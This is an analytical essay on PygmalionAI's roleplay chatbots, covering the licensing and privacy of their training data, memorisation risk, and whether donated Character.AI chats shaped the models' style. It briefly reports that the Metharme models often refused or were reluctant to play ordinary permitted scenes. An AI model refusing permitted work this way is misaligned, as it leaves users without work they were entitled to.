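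The forums are the most troubling source. They supplied roughly 100 million tokens, if PygmalionAI measured their share in tokens. People wrote both sides of these roleplays, often with partners they knew, so copyright is much more likely to cover this text than a chatbot's replies. *Pygmalion-2 13B*, PygmalionAI's page for the larger model, describes the data only as "acquired from various RP forums". Since PygmalionAI names neither the forums nor the story site, their writers can't easily find out whether their work is in the dataset. These writers had no upload form, and nobody offered them a private option.

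Club Floyd is a group that plays text adventures together and posts the transcripts. Each transcript contains the players' commands and long passages by the game's author. Anyone can read the transcripts online, but the players couldn't license the author's passages, just as a Character.AI user couldn't license somebody else's character.

Latitude, an AI company, had already used the text_adventures.txt file. That doesn't show that the original authors had agreed, and any permission they gave Latitude wouldn't automatically have passed to PygmalionAI.

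Text from commercial models may also have been restricted by contract. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 prohibited customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and restricted scraping. Anthropic's terms prohibited scraping, as well as automated use except through its API. Whoever generated OpenOrca or Airoboros may have broken such terms, but PygmalionAI used collections made by others and would have been bound only by its own agreements. The users who submitted Claude logs were in much the same position as the Character.AI contributors.

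PIPPA was one of the better sources in the mixture compared with the forum posts and scraped stories, because at least one person behind each log had chosen to donate it, even if some donors overlooked the setting for public release.

### What a dataset licence can grant

Gosling and Dale write that anyone may use PIPPA "freely for their respective purposes". Darkknight535's copy is labelled Apache 2.0, a permissive licence designed for software. A reader could easily take either to mean that no one else has rights in the text.

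A licence can only grant rights that the licensor holds. PygmalionAI could license its own work, such as how it selected and organised the records, to the extent that the law protects this. It could also pass on any rights contributors had given it in their own messages, though an agreement of a couple of sentences may not have made clear what those rights were. It could not license a character definition on behalf of an author who had never agreed, release a contributor from a contract with Character.AI, or waive the privacy rights of a friend named in a chat.

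Material under the Apache licence comes without any warranty of title or non-infringement, so the person who applies the licence doesn't promise that they had the right to license the material. Someone who downloads the dataset in good faith and republishes it can still infringe an author's copyright, because American law doesn't require intent for infringement.

PygmalionAI offers Pygmalion-2 13B for commercial and non-commercial use under Meta's Llama 2 licence. That licence covers Meta's model, and Meta had no rights in the forum posts to grant. If Pygmalion-2 can reproduce a long passage from a post, the writer still has the same claim to that passage. PygmalionAI's published settings specify four passes over the training data, and repetition generally makes a model more likely to memorise text.

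## Did the donated chats give the models their character?

PygmalionAI's developers believe the donated chats did give the models their character. When they released Pygmalion-2 in September 2023, they wrote that "a fine-tuned model takes after its fine-tuning data", and that soulless data makes a soulless model. They described Pygmalion-6B, an early model trained partly on donated chats, as the one the community considered to have the most "soul".

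Nobody defined "soul", but in context it seems to mean lively, inventive replies that stay in character. PygmalionAI reports no survey or ratings behind the community's verdict, but many users probably agreed with it, since the developers had little to gain from ranking an old model above their newer ones. It is much harder to tell whether the donated chats were the reason.

### What went into Pygmalion-6B

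PygmalionAI built Pygmalion 6B on GPT-J-6B, an open base model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. According to the model's Hugging Face page, the developers started from ConvoGPT, a version of GPT-J with further training, presumably on conversations. They then fine-tuned it on 56 MB of dialogue from several sources, for about 5,000 steps and 48.5 million tokens.

The 48.5 million tokens must include repeats, because a 56 MB dataset with that many tokens would have little more than one character per token, and English text usually has about four. At four characters per token, the dataset has about 14 million tokens, so the model was trained on the data about three and a half times. Unusual names and asterisks split into more tokens, so the number of passes may be closer to three.

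This model can't have learned from much more than half of what contributors eventually gave. Even if all 56 MB came from donated chats and the average message had only 100 characters, which is probably too low, the file would hold 560,000 messages, about half as many as PIPPA. The training logs in PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-6b* begin on 5 January 2023, less than three weeks after 11b's code repository opened. Anyone could use PIPPA's submission times to count how many public logs had arrived by then.

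PygmalionAI doesn't report what share of the 56 MB came from Character.AI. *DIY*, an anonymous community page, is weak evidence, but it lists SODA, LIGHT, Character.AI chats and "other stuff". SODA is a large set of everyday dialogues that researchers generated with an OpenAI model, and PygmalionAI later removed OpenAI-written roleplay because it found such text uncreative. If the list is right, the model with the most soul may have learned partly from similar text, which would weaken the developers' theory.

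### Learning to write like Character.AI

Fine-tuning makes a model slightly more likely to produce the token that came next in the training text. In a Character.AI reply, Character.AI's model generated that token. Over millions of tokens, the smaller model learns to imitate the other model's style, such as how long its replies are and how it mixes speech with gestures between asterisks.

Style is easier to copy than ability. *RoleLLM* (2023) describes two smaller models that learned roleplay from a specially built dataset and came close to a system using GPT-4. But the researchers designed the method for single questions and answers, which test how a character speaks much more than whether a model can follow a plot for 200 messages.

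Gosling and Dale suspect that Character.AI's model itself learned its style from a collection of good roleplay writing. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models readily repeat their fine-tuning data. They argue that training on another model's output is therefore partly training on that model's original data. In one test, they generated about 930,000 examples with the open model OLMo 2 and used them to fine-tune a smaller version, which came close to the original on most benchmarks but not on following instructions. Some of Pygmalion-6B's charm may therefore come indirectly from unknown roleplayers whose writing Character.AI had used.

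PygmalionAI warned that Pygmalion-6B was not suitable for minors and would produce X-rated content "under certain circumstances", which it didn't specify. The model probably didn't learn this by imitating Character.AI's replies, since most of them had presumably passed that site's filter. Likelier causes are contributors' own messages, the other dialogue sources, ConvoGPT's training and the base model, whose documentation, *GPT-J-6B*, warns that it may generate harmful or offensive text. The published recipe also includes no step that would have taught the model to refuse.

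### Other possible causes

A stronger base model usually gives better roleplay. In *PersonaArena* (2026), scores generally rose as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. But PygmalionAI's next models used stronger bases and users liked them less, which makes Pygmalion-6B's reputation harder to explain.

ConvoGPT is a more plausible alternative to the donated chats as the source of the models' character. hakurei's *convogpt-staging*, which holds the model's files, has a readme of only 82 bytes, too short to describe the training data. In the thread that sweetamino started, Merry mentioned two earlier chat models based on GPT-J, c1-6B and convo-6B, which had gone offline over privacy concerns. The names suggest a link to ConvoGPT but don't establish one. If ConvoGPT was already lively, some of the character attributed to the donated chats may have come from other people's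 conversations in its training data.

Users also supplied much of the character. Pygmalion-6B's prompt began with a description of the character, and PygmalionAI suggested adding sample conversations to show how the character should speak. For Pygmalion-2, the developers found that a few phrases in the prompt seemed to matter most, including a demand for "detailed, creative, immersive" replies. Base models may also already contain information about famous characters. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) reports that large models did worse in roleplay comparisons when researchers hid the characters' names.

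Choosing among replies can make a chatbot more engaging without changing the text it learned from. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used a second model to reject weak replies. On Chai Research's chat platform, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30% for a chatbot based on GPT-J, the same base as Pygmalion-6B. Users do much the same by hand when they discard replies until they get a good one.

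Users' expectations probably helped as well. Pygmalion-6B's first users had left a filtered site for a free model that some of them had helped to make, and they knew which model they were talking to. They may have become harder to please by the time its successors came out.

### Metharme and Pygmalion-2

The closest thing to an experiment is the series of models that followed.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Prompt format |
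|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion-6B | GPT-J-6B, through ConvoGPT | 56 MB of dialogue | Character description and chat |
| Pygmalion 7B | LLaMA-7B | Part of the data from another version of Pygmalion-6B | Character description and chat |
| Metharme 7B and 13B | LLaMA | Instructions, roleplay, stories and conversations | Plain-language instructions |
| Pygmalion-2 7B and 13B | Llama 2 | Early PIPPA logs, forums, stories and instructions | As for Metharme |
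| Pygmalion-3 12B | Mistral Nemo | PIPPA, forums, creative writing and instructions | ChatML, a common chat format |

Metharme was an attempt at a roleplay model that users could also direct with ordinary instructions, according to the copy of its description in Neko-Institute-of-Science's *Metharme 7B*. PygmalionAI reported that people called many of its replies "soulless" and that it was often reluctant to play particular scenes or refused outright. The developers blamed the refusals on poorly cleaned training data.

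PygmalionAI was almost certainly right about the refusals. Meta had not trained LLaMA to act as a cautious assistant, so fine-tuning is by far the most likely source. This is the best evidence in the series that a model resembles its training data, but it only shows that bad data caused a fault. PygmalionAI concluded that soulful data must therefore make a soulful model, which doesn't follow. Metharme's roleplay data probably included the donated chats, and if it did, they weren't enough to offset the bad data.

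For Pygmalion-2, the developers removed all pure roleplay data written by OpenAI models, along with several instruction sets of doubtful quality. They added text from Anthropic's Claude, which users found more expressive. They also limited PIPPA to logs that contributors had submitted before Pygmalion-6B's release, partly to keep it from overwhelming the other data and partly to use "the same logs" as that model. The logs can't have been exactly the same, because Pygmalion-6B was almost certainly trained on withheld logs too.

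A lot of text written by OpenAI models stayed in the training data, including up to 400,000 GPT-4 answers and some roleplay in the Airoboros collection. The base model and the training code also changed. According to *Metharme 13b*, the developers had trained Metharme 13B as a LoRA, a small set of added parameters that they then merged into the model. Pygmalion-2's published settings show no such step. The developers also revised Pygmalion-2 repeatedly in response to testers. If Pygmalion-2 was livelier than Metharme, any of these changes could have been responsible.

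A blind comparison of Pygmalion 7B with Metharme 7B and Pygmalion-6B could have helped to separate the effect of the base model from that of the data, but PygmalionAI's account doesn't mention how users ranked Pygmalion 7B. Neko-Institute-of-Science's *pygmalion-7b* describes Pygmalion 7B as a LLaMA-7B model trained on part of the data for a version of Pygmalion-6B. It therefore had the same base model as Metharme 7B and probably shared much of its data with Pygmalion-6B.

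Pygmalion-3 was also trained on PIPPA. The developers ran a single pass of LoRA training over hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Pygmalion-3 12B*, but they don't say what share of those tokens came from PIPPA or whether they kept the early cut-off date.

### Testers, benchmarks and engagement

PygmalionAI found that benchmark scores didn't track what its testers preferred, and that some versions with better scores were worse models. This isn't surprising, because the benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning. Pygmalion 7B scored 35.7% on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, and Pygmalion-2 7B scored 49.2%. The newer base model probably accounts for most of that gap, and MMLU doesn't measure how well either model plays a character.

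The testers' preferences are more relevant but hard to weigh, because PygmalionAI doesn't report how many testers there were, how they rated the models, or whether they knew which model they were using.

In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on Chai's platform, assigning new users to different chatbots and following them for 30 days. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 held users' attention considerably better than Pygmalion-6B, Vicuna 13B or Chai's own six-billion-parameter model. A chatbot that picked one of those three smaller models at random for each reply did better than GPT-3.5. On the researchers' fitted measure of initial engagement, where Pygmalion-6B is the baseline and zero by definition, Chai's model scored 0.2, GPT-3.5 0.5 and the random mixture 1.7.

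An OpenAI model, of the kind PygmalionAI found lacking in creativity, kept people chatting longer than the model with the most soul. This is evidence that soul and engagement are different things, but it isn't a fair test of the donated chats, because Lu and colleagues had further fine-tuned the smaller models and added a system that rejected weak replies. They also give the group size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another. Chai's model may itself descend from a Pygmalion model, since its file name includes "pyg".

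### Learning the contributor's side of the chat

Developers can choose which parts of a conversation a model learns to write. PygmalionAI's earlier program, *training-code*, gave the model the whole prompt but by default counted its errors only on the reply. The published settings for Pygmalion-2 include "train_on_inputs: true", which counts errors on the prompt too. Pygmalion-2 was therefore trained to predict the contributors' messages and the character definitions as well as the characters' replies, over four passes through the data.

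Pygmalion-2's four passes over its training data make it more likely to have memorised contributors' words. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B. They gave each model 12 to 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes, often before the model performed at its best. Their datasets had at most 5,000 examples and no roleplay, so the rates don't carry over to Pygmalion-2, but four passes are still enough to cause concern.

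Exact matching also misses many near-copies of training data. Barbero and colleagues gave open models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. The output often resembled real training examples with small changes, and the researchers estimate that character-by-character matching would miss at least nine-tenths of such cases. They also found that questions became more likely after reinforcement learning, even though it rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the question. Counting errors only on replies during training may therefore reduce the risk without removing it.

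The people who wrote the characters are probably more exposed to memorisation than the contributors. Barbero and colleagues found that models were more likely to memorise text that recurs in similar forms. PIPPA has about 21 conversations per character, and each opens with that character's greeting. If the training file kept the repeats in similar proportion, Pygmalion-2 was trained on an average greeting about 80 times over four passes, but on a contributor's one-off confession only four times.

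For contributors, Pygmalion-6B is the more serious case, because its training probably went through the withheld logs three or more times. PygmalionAI doesn't report whether that run trained the model to predict users' messages. The run's log files come from a machine called "uft-2", which is weak evidence that it did, because the project uses "UFT" for unsupervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict all of the text.

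PygmalionAI could test for leaks directly by checking the model's output against the withheld logs. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a similar test for models that fill in gaps in a text. The researchers train a model on prompts and replies, then use known replies to try to recover private prompts. Pygmalion-6B writes from left to right, so a tester would more naturally give it the start of a withheld chat and check whether it reproduces the rest.

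### A comparison that would settle it

A proper test would start several models from the same ConvoGPT weights and change only the fine-tuning data. The first would get the original 56 MB. The second would get the same mixture with human-written roleplay in place of the donated chats. The third would keep the contributors' messages and the characters but replace every Character.AI reply with one from a different model. If people preferred the first model to the third, Character.AI's style would explain the preference. If they liked those two equally and preferred both to the second, the explanation would be the scenes that contributors and character authors had set up. ConvoGPT without further training should also be tested, in case the models' character was already present before fine-tuning.

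Raters would need to hold long conversations without knowing which model they were talking to. The characters should be new, so that they don't appear in any model's training data. Every model should get the same character definitions and settings, and only one attempt at each reply. Training each version more than once would show how much of the difference between versions was due to chance.

*BEYOND DIALOGUE* (2024) gives some reason to expect an effect. It compared models before and after roleplay training, and its annotators found the trained ones more natural and less "mechanical". But two other models trained only on roleplay data did badly on human-likeness and coherence, so roleplay text alone guarantees neither. *PingPong* (2024) offers a cheaper way to test models, in which one language model plays a random internet user and another judges the chat. Given PygmalionAI's experience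 with benchmarks, human raters should make the final judgment.

Repeating Pygmalion-6B's training run would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. One modern data-centre chip could do that in a few hours. The original data is harder to get. Outsiders could use the early public logs in PIPPA, but only PygmalionAI could repeat the run with the withheld logs, provided it still has the training file.
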